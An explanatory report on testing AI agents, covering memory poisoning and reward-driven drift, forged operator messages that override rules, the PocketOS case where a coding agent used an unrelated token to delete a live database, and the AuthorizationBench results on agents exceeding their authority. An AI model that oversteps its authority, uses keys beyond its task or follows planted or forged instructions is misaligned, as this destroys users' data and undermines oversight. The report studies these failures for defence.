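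Longer input could have explained this, because the strategies take up space in the context. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of length from the effect of the experience itself. The agents collected experience only from harmless web tasks and then received harmful ones. In a control condition, extra system instructions of the same length replaced the experience. The table shows how often five models carried out the harmful tasks.

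| Model | No experience | With experience | Same length, no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Claude's increase alone could be chance because it is small, but all five models moved in the same direction and the control stayed close to the starting rate, so the content of the experience seems to matter. Zhao and colleagues suggest that successful runs show a model how to complete tasks but not when to stop. Storing refusals as well reduced the harm, but the agents then also refused harmless requests.

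An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from ratings. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent with a memory of past actions and ratings, and asked it ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it began to associate refunds with good ratings. This was one simulated history with few questions, so the timing could easily differ in another run, but the shop's assistant could learn the same association.

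The researchers also wrote 40 cases in which past ratings favoured a bad choice. Seven leading models of 2025 made that choice 71.8% of the time on average with the memories, and never without them. Telling the models to treat memories as "for reference only" lowered the rate to 51.4%. The cases were designed to mislead, so neither figure estimates how often memories lead models to bad choices in ordinary use.

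Someone may also plant text in an agent's memory. Agents read emails and documents from outsiders, and *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that agents with long-term memory tend to keep every interaction. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with a mixture of correct and misleading memories and with simulated users who praised risky shortcuts. The average rate of unsafe responses rose from 71.6% in the first round to 84.9% in the second and 87.8% in the third.

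Only part of that rise can be due to memory. In the tool-use tests, Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 78.3% to 89.2% over the three rounds without any memory, almost the same as with memory, so the later tasks were probably harder. The evidence from question-answering is stronger. There, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 67% of first-round questions with the misleading memories and 27% without them. A tool for correcting memories, combined with web search and safety instructions, reduced the rate to 19%.

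### Tests of stored state

An agent's error rate may change between March and June because of its memory or because its work has changed. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from a mailbox at Enron, the energy company, as it approached collapse. Violations accumulated with or without memory because the emails were becoming more sensitive. The researchers therefore saved read-only copies of the memory at different points and put the same questions to an agent using each copy and to one with no memory. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent without it answered safely and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored entry. Measured this way, violations still increased as memory grew. Some of the questions came from a pilot in which at least one system had failed, so those rates don't apply to everyday use.

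The shop can use this method on its refund assistant every week, with a copy of the live memory and with an empty memory. It can also test each mechanism separately.

To test compaction, testers need a history long enough to trigger it several times. Lowering the compaction threshold makes the test quicker, and the shop should run this version on every release. Some tests still need the full-length history, because restrictions are more likely to be kept when the history is short. After each compaction, the test should check whether the summary still contains the restriction, then send "Keep going" and use a stand-in payment service to record every action the agent attempts. Both checks are necessary because an agent may ignore a restriction that is still in the summary, or happen to behave well without one. For Yue's agent, several runs on a copy of the large inbox, with a stand-in for the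 delete function, would have been enough. At the 30% failure rate in the re-created task, a single run would miss the fault 70% of the time, and ten independent runs about 3% of the time.

To test how an agent handles old and contradictory memory entries, testers can store an address, then a correction, then months of unrelated notes, and ask the agent where to send a parcel. They should repeat the test with the correction in the current conversation, which is where the agent in the Enron example went wrong.

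To check that users' data stays separate, they can put a unique marker, such as an invented order number, in one customer's notes and ask related questions as another customer. Al-Tawaha and colleagues planted markers in credential files and searched the agent's replies, the files it wrote and the log of its tool calls. Searching only the replies could miss a leak into a file. The shop's code should also restrict each search to the current customer's notes, which prevents this kind of leak more reliably than any instruction to the model.

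Deletion is the hardest to test, because the entry's absence from the database says nothing about summaries and profiles made from it. The condition to test is:

P(answer | stored, then deleted) = P(answer | never stored)

Suppose the shop deletes the false note about free returns for life. Testers build a second memory from the same conversations, leaving out that claim, and ask the assistant about a late return 50 times with each memory. If it offers a free return six times with the edited memory and never with the rebuilt one, something from the note has probably survived. If it never offers one with either, that is reassuring, but a true rate of up to about 6% could still produce no failures in 50 runs. For stronger evidence, the shop can record which entries each summary came from, delete any summaries that drew on the note, and rebuild them from the remaining entries.

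### Keeping the restriction outside the context

One way to protect an instruction from compaction is to store it separately and add it back afterwards. Wang and colleagues had a small model collect users' restrictions in a register as the conversation went on. More than 90% of the restrictions survived, and models then chose the compliant option in 93% to 96% of two-choice tests, compared with about 54% with compaction alone, which is close to chance. This improvement takes little compute, but the register was weakest on restrictions on actions, the kind Yue had given, and missed about 12% of them.

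A restriction that is always in the context still works only if the model follows it. Chen added rules back word for word after every compaction and found no violations in the main test. When a forged operator message cancelled the rules, models broke them in 17% of runs. Labelling the rules as impossible to override lowered this only to 10%. As with prompt injection, the models had no reliable way to tell a real policy change from a forged one.

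For a binding restriction, ordinary code should therefore make the decision. In Yue's case, the email connector could apply this rule:

delete(e) runs only if e ∈ A

Here e is an email and A is the list of emails that Yue has approved on a screen the agent cannot operate. A starts empty. If compaction removes her instruction, the agent may still request a deletion, but the connector will refuse it. Listing individual emails also prevents approval for one account from carrying over to another. A stop button should likewise cancel the connector's access to the mailbox rather than send the model another message to interpret.

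Yue's instruction was precise enough for code to enforce. Testers can check the connector with an empty list, an approved email and an unapproved one, without running a model.

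## Permissions: the PocketOS deletion and tests of delegated authority

A connector that refuses unapproved deletions protects a mailbox only if the agent cannot reach the mailbox another way. In April 2026, a programming agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, got around such limits without any attack or deception. While working on a test copy of the software, it took a key from an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database.

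The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the details come from two interested parties. PocketOS founder Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, blamed Cursor and the database's host, Railway, and said he had contacted lawyers. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

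### From a staging task to a deleted database

Developers test changes in *staging*, a copy of the system that customers don't use, before moving them to *production*, the live system. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into what Crane calls a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, which is where Railway stores a service's data. This required an API token, a string of characters that the server uses to identify the sender of a request and check what the sender may do. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.

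The agent then sent a single request containing the `volumeDelete` operation and a volume ID. The production database disappeared, along with the backups that Crane could see. He says this took nine seconds.

Neither account explains how the agent came to send the ID of a production volume. When Crane asked, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. Like the inbox agent's apology, this message was written afterwards and is weak evidence of the cause. A trace of the commands the agent ran before the request would be much better evidence, because it could show where the ID came from.

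Crane discovered the loss almost at once and contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the businesses rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

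Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of Cooper and Crane making contact. Including the wait before that contact, PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

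The deletion almost certainly happened on Friday 24 April 2026, though reports give different dates. Crane places it on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* also gives the 24th. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* gives 25 April, the day Crane published his post. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is dated 27 April, by which time the story had spread.

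### Two accounts of what failed

| | Crane's account | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Every token works as a master key, and nothing warned him that one made for domains could delete data | Narrower tokens existed, but this one had access to the whole account, and the choice was not obvious |
| Backups | Railway kept them in the volume they were meant to protect | Railway also kept copies elsewhere, and the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable |
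| Confirmation | One request deleted production data with no check | The API ran valid requests at once, while the dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours |
| Responsibility | Mainly Railway and Cursor | An agent with a full-access token, and an old API route without the delay |

Each is partly right about credentials. Crane was wrong that tokens could not be limited by environment, since a project token works only in one environment of one project, according to Railway's *Public API*. But he was right that they could not be limited by operation. An answer in a later forum thread, *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, confirms that Railway has no read-only tokens. Crane needed a token to manage domains. If those domains belonged to the live service, even the narrowest suitable token would have worked in production and could presumably have deleted the same volume.

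The disagreement over backups is mostly about what a customer could know. Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway did keep copies elsewhere, but Crane could neither see nor restore them. Before April, PocketOS had no evidence that it could recover from a deleted volume. It could have tested this by deleting a volume in a test project and trying to restore it.

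The missing delay seems the most serious fault, because with a delay, any mistaken deletion by a person, a script or an agent would have caused only a short outage. Railway had already built this safeguard, but not into every route. Crane quotes Cooper as first responding that this should not have been possible and "We have evals for this." Abdelwahab describes evaluations that continually test Railway's own agent, which has to submit deletions for a user's review. If Cooper meant those evaluations, they tested a different agent and a different route from the ones involved in the deletion. Dai and colleagues found possible gaps of this kind in most of the agent projects they examined.

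An ordinary test would have exposed the gap by creating three disposable volumes, deleting one each through the dashboard, the command-line program and the API, and then trying to restore all three. The API deletion would have failed this test even if no one at Railway had thought about AI agents.

Cooper told ABC News the cause was a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token. Crane accepted some of the blame, writing in a reply quoted by PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) that his company's mistake was keeping a production key on its computer. Cursor's part is harder to judge, because Crane points out that Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop commands from damaging production but does not say whether his copy was set to ask before running commands. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

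Crane also argues that the agent broke explicit safety rules in its prompt. The rule the agent quoted back to him prohibits destructive *git* commands, which change the stored history of a program's code. A request to delete a disk is not a git command, so the rule as quoted did not cover it. Another rule, never to guess, did apply, but code cannot enforce it, and a model may not recognise its own assumption as a guess.

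### Why the request was valid

The API checked that the token was genuine and that it allowed the operation. As Abdelwahab explains, automatic deployment scripts rely on the API to carry out any authenticated request, and the agent's request looked no different from theirs. It contained nothing about the task in staging or what Crane wanted. The token gave the agent permission to delete the volume, although the agent was authorized only to do a routine job in staging.

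An agent's permissions can also be wider than the ones anybody meant to give it. If it can read files and run commands, they include whatever any key within its reach allows:

P(agent) = P(k₁) ∪ P(k₂) ∪ … ∪ P(kₙ)

Here k₁ to kₙ are all the keys the agent can read, P(k) is the set of operations a key allows, and ∪ combines the sets. If one forgotten token gives access to a whole account, limits on the other keys do not protect that account. A list of the tools PocketOS had connected to Cursor would not have included this token. To find it, someone would have had to search the computer for keys, using the same access as the agent, and then look up what each key allowed.

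Neither account mentions a new release or setting just before the deletion. The token was already in the file and the API already deleted volumes without delay, so nothing would have triggered a test suite that ran only when something changed.

Railway changed the API within days so that a deleted volume remains recoverable for 48 hours, and it also delayed the deletion of backups. In its release notes of 1 May, Railway (2026) links the change directly to this case. It also promised to make each token's level of access clearer. Abdelwahab's conclusion that the issue "can't happen moving forward" is true of this exact request, but the change does not reduce any token's access, and it would not help if an agent emptied the database's tables and left the volume in place.

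### A benchmark for staying within authority

PocketOS is one case, and it became famous because the damage was so large. An agent that exceeds its authority without breaking anything rarely makes the news. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) introduced *AuthorizationBench*, which measures how often agents take unauthorized actions, whether or not those actions cause harm.

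Each task has an *authorization contract* with three parts. The table shows an example from the benchmark and an invented contract for a case like PocketOS.

| Part of the contract | Forum example | Staging example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Find out why a program will not compile, and consult a forum | Get the staging system working again |
| Completion criteria | The agent reports the correct fix | Staging starts and accepts its credentials |
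| Unauthorized actions | Posting on the forum from the user's account | Using a key from outside the task, or deleting any volume |

Claude Opus 5.5 labels separately whether the agent met at least one completion criterion and whether it took at least one of the unauthorized actions. In the forum example, an agent published sensitive code in a post and then reported the right fix, so it completed the task but exceeded its authority. In a sample of 100 runs, a human's labels matched the model's on completion in all 100 and on authorization in 97.

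Zhang and colleagues began with 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped its authority, and produced 242 variations by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. The pressure might be a vague instruction, an expired order in the agent's memory, or a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. The last resembles the situation at PocketOS. Some tasks instead contain malicious text that orders the forbidden action or forges approval for it.

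The agents work in a simulated environment that never blocks the forbidden action but always leaves an authorized way to finish the task. They can contact a simulated user, who answers questions and refuses out-of-scope requests but doesn't volunteer information.

The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at low and high reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations. Each configuration attempted all 286 tasks once, producing 6,864 trajectories.

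Agents took an unauthorized action in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. As in other tests, the rate also varied by harness. Averaged over both effort levels, GPT-5.6 Sol took an unauthorized action in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

A test that checks only whether the agent finished its task would miss most of the unauthorized actions. Agents completed 6,327 of the runs, and 1,209 of those (19.1%) included an unauthorized action. The rate was also about one in five in the unfinished runs, so completing the task did not indicate whether the agent had stayed within its authority.

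More reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. For individual pairs of model and harness, the change ranged from a fall of 5.9 percentage points to a rise of 5.6, but none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A company therefore cannot assume that a higher effort setting will keep an agent within bounds.

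The researchers also compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the pressure was malicious. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under malicious injection. Developers have trained models to recognise injected commands, which may be why helpful-looking shortcuts led agents to overstep more often. But the comparison depends on how tempting the researchers made each text, and the injections did not adapt to the model as a determined attacker would. The result is a good reason to test ordinary situations as well as attacks, but it does not justify worrying less about attackers.

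Another 91 pairs differed in whether the forbidden action did direct harm, such as losing data or money. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when it did and 20.8% when it didn't, a gap that could be due to chance. Oversteps that did no direct harm made up more than a third of all oversteps in the benchmark, and a test that checks only for damage would classify them all as safe.

### What the 19.2% leaves out

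Zhang and colleagues' 19.2% is the rate at which agents exceeded their authority in difficult situations without outside protection, not an estimate for everyday use. Every task was based on a case in which an agent had already overstepped, and each contains a temptation to do so again, which most everyday tasks do not. The simulated environment also left out the technical blocks that would stop some of these actions in a well-run company. The experiment therefore does not support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them.

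The benchmark could miss oversteps in other ways. It counts only the actions listed in each contract, so an agent that took any other unwanted action would pass. Runs ended after about five minutes or 35 turns, too soon to reveal failures that develop over days or after repeated compaction. The original cases also came from public sources in English, which probably overrepresent dramatic or amusing failures.

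Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the simulated user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and subject area, but it doesn't show that asking prevents overstepping. Agents may be more likely to ask when the limit is easy to notice, and they might have behaved well in those tasks anyway. To test whether asking helps, researchers would have to require it in a random half of the runs.

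Even then, the result would depend on who answers. The simulated user knew exactly what was out of scope and always refused it. An experiment on permission prompts shows that real users are less reliable.

The method is easier to apply to other systems than the number is. The shop could write contracts for its refund assistant from its own records. One contract might instruct the assistant to find out why a customer's refund failed. The criterion would be a correct explanation, and the unauthorized action would be issuing the refund again. An error message ending with "Retry payment?" would be a realistic temptation. The shop should run each case twice, once with its technical limits in place and once in a simulation without them. The first run shows whether the whole system is acceptable, and the second shows how much it depends on the limits.

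### Narrow credentials and separate environments

*Least privilege* is the old security rule that a person or program should have only the permissions its job requires. It suits agents well because it doesn't depend on predicting what the model will do. If the only token the PocketOS agent could reach had been limited to staging, its request to delete a production volume would have failed, regardless of how it interpreted the ID.

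The rule applies to everything the agent can reach. Railway now recommends that agents connect through its MCP server, where the user chooses the projects and the tokens expire quickly. This is better than keeping a long-lived token in a file. But an agent that can also run commands on a developer's computer could still find an old token there and bypass the server, so old tokens need to be removed too. For the same reason, Abdelwahab overstates the protection in saying that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

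Narrow credentials can't determine whether the shop owes a particular refund, so testers still have to check the assistant's judgement. Where a service doesn't offer narrow enough keys, people often rely on instructions in the prompt instead. The forum answer about Railway suggests telling the agent to ask before it changes production. That is worth doing, but PocketOS's prompt already contained similar rules.

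Separate development and live environments are supposed to contain mistakes made during development, but giving them different names is not enough if one key gives access to both. In July 2026, a Russian news report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), described a case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data. Laboratories reported in 2026 that agents under test had reached outside systems, so a test environment's permissions need assurance too.

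The separation is easy to test without a model. A program on the agent's computer can try each key found there to read a harmless record that exists only in production. Every attempt should fail. The shop should repeat this check every night as well as at each release, because a developer can save a new key to a file on any day.

### Actions that can be undone

An undo period protects against mistakes that nobody foresaw. It also lets an agent work quickly, because no one has to approve each deletion in advance. Railway's 48-hour undo period would have been more than enough for Crane, who noticed the deletion within minutes.

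But the undo period has to be longer than the time needed to notice a mistake. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour period would have ended on Sunday afternoon. If the agent had deleted an archive that staff open only on weekdays, nobody would have looked for it until after the data was permanently deleted. If the agent's token can also end the undo period early or delete the backups, an agent that is tidying up could remove that protection along with the data.

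Many actions cannot be undone. The shop cannot recall an email, and it may never recover a refund it has paid. It can instead delay these actions, for example by sending refunds to the bank an hour after the assistant requests them. The delay affects customers little and gives staff time to stop a run of strange payments, provided a person or a monitoring system is watching for them. It does not protect against a leak of personal data, because the harm is done as soon as an outsider reads the data.

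Testers should delete a copy of the order database with the agent's own key, then time the staff who would be on duty as they restore it. The test passes if the staff recover all the data within the time the shop says it can manage. PocketOS eventually got its data back, but Crane would have learned from such a test in March that he couldn't restore it himself.

### What people approve

Crane's first proposal was that every destructive operation should require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to a person. That seems right for deleting a production database, which happens so rarely that the extra step would cause little disruption.

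The confirmation has to show what the command will do. If Cursor had displayed the command and waited for approval, Crane would have seen `volumeDelete` and a string of letters and digits. He might well have approved it if he had assumed, as the agent did, that the volume belonged to staging. Railway's server could have provided a better message, because it could look up the environment, the services using the volume and the time of the last change, and warn that the request would delete a live database.

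Even clear requests do not guarantee good decisions. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about failures in which an agent departs from what its user expected. The users considered the failures they rated as more severe to be harder to notice. The study collected opinions about described scenarios and did not measure what people catch, but the results suggest that it is risky to rely on users to spot the worst mistakes.

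*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), published in August, reports a more direct test. In the experiment, 113 people without professional software backgrounds each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model reviewed the actions automatically. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

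The third group's rules blocked the smallest share of excessive actions. That share was 20.1 percentage points lower than with approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than with automatic review (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 25.8). The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 per person, but they did not reliably save time once the time spent writing them was included.

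This happened because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act, and then mostly said yes. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The published numbers allow a rough estimate of the share of excessive actions each design blocked. At four rules per person, 140 rules means 35 people. They faced 245 excessive actions in total and blocked about 40% of them. Adding the published differences between the designs gives about 60% for people asked to approve each action and 54% for automatic review. All three designs therefore let through roughly 40% to 60% of the actions the user had not asked for.

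Yan interprets the "ask" rules as a reluctance to commit, which may be right, but the experiment also gave people good reason to choose "ask". For spending, sending and deleting, the simulated day included both actions the task required and actions that went too far. "Never" would have blocked the necessary actions, and "allow" would have permitted the excessive ones. A general rule about deletion can't specify which files the user wants deleted. Reading private information was the only category in which every action covered by the rule was excessive.

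The experiment's participants also had no real money or messages at stake, so they may have been more careless than they would be with their own accounts. But they had only 18 decisions to make, far fewer than someone who supervises an agent all day will face. The three designs differed in several ways at once, so the results do not show which feature made the rules weaker.

Standing rules still make sense where one answer is always right. The shop can tell the refund assistant never to delete an order record, because no customer request requires it, and can allow every order lookup. For actions in between, the approval request should give the person the facts needed to decide. For example, a request to approve a refund above the limit should show staff the order total and earlier payments beside the refund amount.

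The shop can also test the staff who approve requests. It could add invented requests that move no money, such as a second refund on an order already refunded in full, and count how many the staff refuse. If they approve 30 of 100, the approval step stops at most 70% of such mistakes, and any claim that relies on that step has to use that figure. The shop should repeat the test after a few months, when approval prompts have become routine.

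## Testing by repeated runs and recorded traces

Suppose the shop tests a new version of the refund assistant on the headphone case, and the assistant finds the exception for faulty goods and pays the 80 dollars. That run shows that the new version can handle the case, but not how often it will, because a model's output can vary even when its input and settings stay the same. A version that gets the case right only half the time would still have a 50% chance of passing a single test.

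A stricter test requires several successes in a row. The measure *pass^k* is the chance that all k runs of a task succeed. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

pass^k = pᵏ

An assistant that handles the case correctly 90% of the time (p = 0.9) has only a 43% chance of eight successes in a row (k = 8). Eight successes in a row would not show that the rate is 90%, since an assistant with a rate of 80% would also get them 17% of the time.

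Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced the measure in *τ-bench*, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. Programmers already used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits code, because tests can pick out a working attempt and discard the rest, but a shop can't pay a refund eight times and keep the best one. To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times, counts the c successes, and calculates what share of the possible sets of k runs contain only successes:

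pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Ten runs contain 45 pairs. If eight of the runs succeeded, both runs succeeded in 28 of those pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 28/45, or 0.62.

In 2024 GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs on the shop tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. That is much higher than the roughly 2% given by the simple formula, 0.61⁸, which assumes that every task is equally hard. If the refund assistant succeeds every time on half its cases and 80% of the time on the other half, its average is 90%, but its pass^8 is 58%, not the 43% the formula gives. Testers therefore have to measure pass^k with repeated runs rather than calculate it from an average.

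### How consistent current agents are

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran each model 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. For Kimi-K3, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time, so a developer who retried each task until it worked would greatly overestimate the model's reliability.

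Ranking models by their average can mislead a buyer who needs consistency. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra beat GLM-5.2 on single runs (40% to 29%) but trailed it on pass^8, the rate of passing all eight repeated runs (7% to 16%). Claude Opus 5.5 led on both measures, with 69% and 44%. A single stored result can also hide inconsistency. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent that passed 24 tasks at least once in five repeats but only 12 of them every time.

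Consistency has improved more slowly than accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, repeating each task five times, rewording the instructions and making tools fail at random. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but the paper's overall reliability score rose only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks. Many models were still sensitive to rewording, so the shop should test "the left side has stopped working" as well as "my headphones are broken".

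Part of that score measures whether repeated runs end the same way, so consistent failure scores as high as consistent success. An assistant that refused every valid refund would get full marks on that part, so the shop also needs the success rate.

Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped well with tool errors, whereas Li and colleagues attributed about 80% of failures to agents that did not recover from a tool problem or carried on as if the call had worked. These findings probably differ because the studies covered different tool problems. Rabanser and colleagues injected technical faults such as time-outs, which an agent can often solve by retrying. Li and colleagues also counted failed lookups and unmet conditions, which require a different plan.

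Tests can be wrong. An earlier review found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, on which the agents' accuracy was much higher. If a case fails in every run, the shop should check that the expected answer is correct before looking for a fault in the assistant.

### How many runs a claim needs

Some failures are serious enough that the shop wants to see none at all, such as sending one customer's refund to another. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives the *rule of three*:

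95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

After 100 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 3%. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, the shop would need about 3,000 clean runs. These figures assume that the runs are representative of real use. Three hundred clean runs of the headphone case put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate for that case, but not for customers who return gifts or dispute a delivery date.

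Comparing two versions takes more runs. Suppose the old version handles 80% of cases correctly and the new one 77%, a drop about as large as the one Anthropic's first evaluations of the length limit missed, if its "3%" meant percentage points. The usual formula for the number of runs per version is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. In a two-sided test, a z₁ of 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally good, and a z₂ of 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.337 / 0.0009, or about 2,900 runs of each version. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take only about 290 runs of each, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

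A paired test can need fewer runs. The shop gives both versions the same cases and looks only at those where one succeeds and the other fails. If only the old version succeeds on 6.5% of cases and only the new one succeeds on 3.5%, about 870 pairs are enough to detect the three-point drop. The saving shrinks as the versions' results differ more often. If their results were independent, they would differ on about 34% of cases, and the shop would again need about 2,900 pairs. Random variation also limits the saving. Two runs of the same Qwen Code release gave different results 12.3% of the time, and at that rate detecting a three-point drop takes about 1,070 pairs.

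The shop can also run each case several times with both versions and compare the number of successes per case. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends a Wilcoxon signed-rank test for this comparison. The test can detect that many cases have dropped from three successes to two, even if few have failed completely.

An overall rate does not show what got worse, and a single failing case is weak evidence. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares groups of similar cases, much as Chishti and colleagues set a threshold for each type of risk. But each group contains fewer runs than the full set. Testing ten groups at the 5% level also gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so the shop has to set a stricter level for each group.

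Before the runs start, the shop should also set the minimum results it will accept, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends. Otherwise, a team that wants to release can see a result of 77% and then decide that it is good enough.

### AgentAssay's third verdict

Few teams can afford thousands of agent runs for each change to a prompt. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a free testing program meant to produce a verdict from fewer runs.

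The developer supplies a test case, a rule for judging the result and a required success rate, such as 85%. The program runs the agent repeatedly and calculates a 95% confidence interval for its success rate. The verdict is *pass* if the whole interval is at or above 85%, *fail* if the whole interval is below 85%, and *inconclusive* otherwise. With 45 successes in 50 runs, the interval is roughly 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive even though the agent succeeded 90% of the time. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the lower end just exceeds 85% and the agent passes.

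To reduce the number of runs, the program can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, using a method the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose it is testing whether the success rate is still 90% or has fallen to 80%. After each run, it divides the probability of the results so far at an 80% success rate by their probability at 90%. Each success multiplies this ratio by 0.8/0.9, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.1. The agent fails the test if the ratio reaches 18 and passes if it falls to 0.105. These limits keep the chance of wrongly failing a good version to about 5% and of wrongly passing a bad one to about 10%. An agent with a true rate of 90% would need about 55 runs on average, compared with about 100 in a test of fixed length.

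The program can also compare *behavioural fingerprints*, which are lists of numbers that summarise the tools the agent used in each trace, how many steps it took, how long its answer was and what the run cost. A statistical test then checks whether the new version's fingerprints differ from the old one's. After about ten trial runs, the program estimates how much the fingerprints vary and calculates how many more runs the test needs. It also reuses stored traces for checks that need no new run, such as whether the agent broke a rule in any past run.

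Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models on shopping, customer support and programming tasks, for a total of $227. In the main comparison, early stopping cut the number of runs from 100 to 22, and adding fingerprints cut it to about 20. Tests with fingerprints detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while tests that checked only for success detected none. The full system used stored traces instead of new runs, which Bhardwaj reports as a saving of 100%.

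No agent failed a task, which weakens these results. Without failures, early stopping ends a test as soon as its rules allow, so the 78% reduction is close to a best case. The tests of success detected nothing because the success rate never fell. Bhardwaj acknowledges in the theoretical part of the report that stored traces can't show how a new version behaves, so the 100% saving doesn't apply to testing new versions, which is what most developers want to do. Tests with deliberately introduced regressions were still in preparation. The runs were also very short, averaging between 106 and 561 tokens depending on the model, whereas a programming agent can use hundreds of thousands on one task.

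The third verdict is still worth adopting. It requires a team to report when 50 runs have not settled the question, and it needs no special software. A changed fingerprint is a good reason to investigate. Fingerprints would probably have flagged the Qwen Code release that used 52% more tokens and solved the same share of tasks. But a change can also mean that the agent has found a shorter route, so it should not block a release automatically.

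### Chronicle's recorded failures

Engineers can estimate how often an agent fails by running it repeatedly. They also need to reproduce individual failures, but running the agent again may produce a different sequence of actions. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, partly solve this problem by recording the inputs and outputs each time the agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. The record also numbers repeated calls to distinguish them.

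In a *full replay*, each of these points returns its recorded output, and no model runs. In a *cut-point replay*, engineers choose some points to run live with new code, and the rest return their recorded outputs.

Suppose the refund assistant once mistook an order number for an amount and requested a refund of 4,127 dollars for order 4127, when the refund tool had no limit. After the engineers add the 100-dollar limit, they replay the run up to the model's request. The test then sends the recorded request to the new refund tool, which runs live against a stand-in for the payment service, and checks that the tool refuses it. The test gives the same result each time and takes a few milliseconds, so it can run on every code change.

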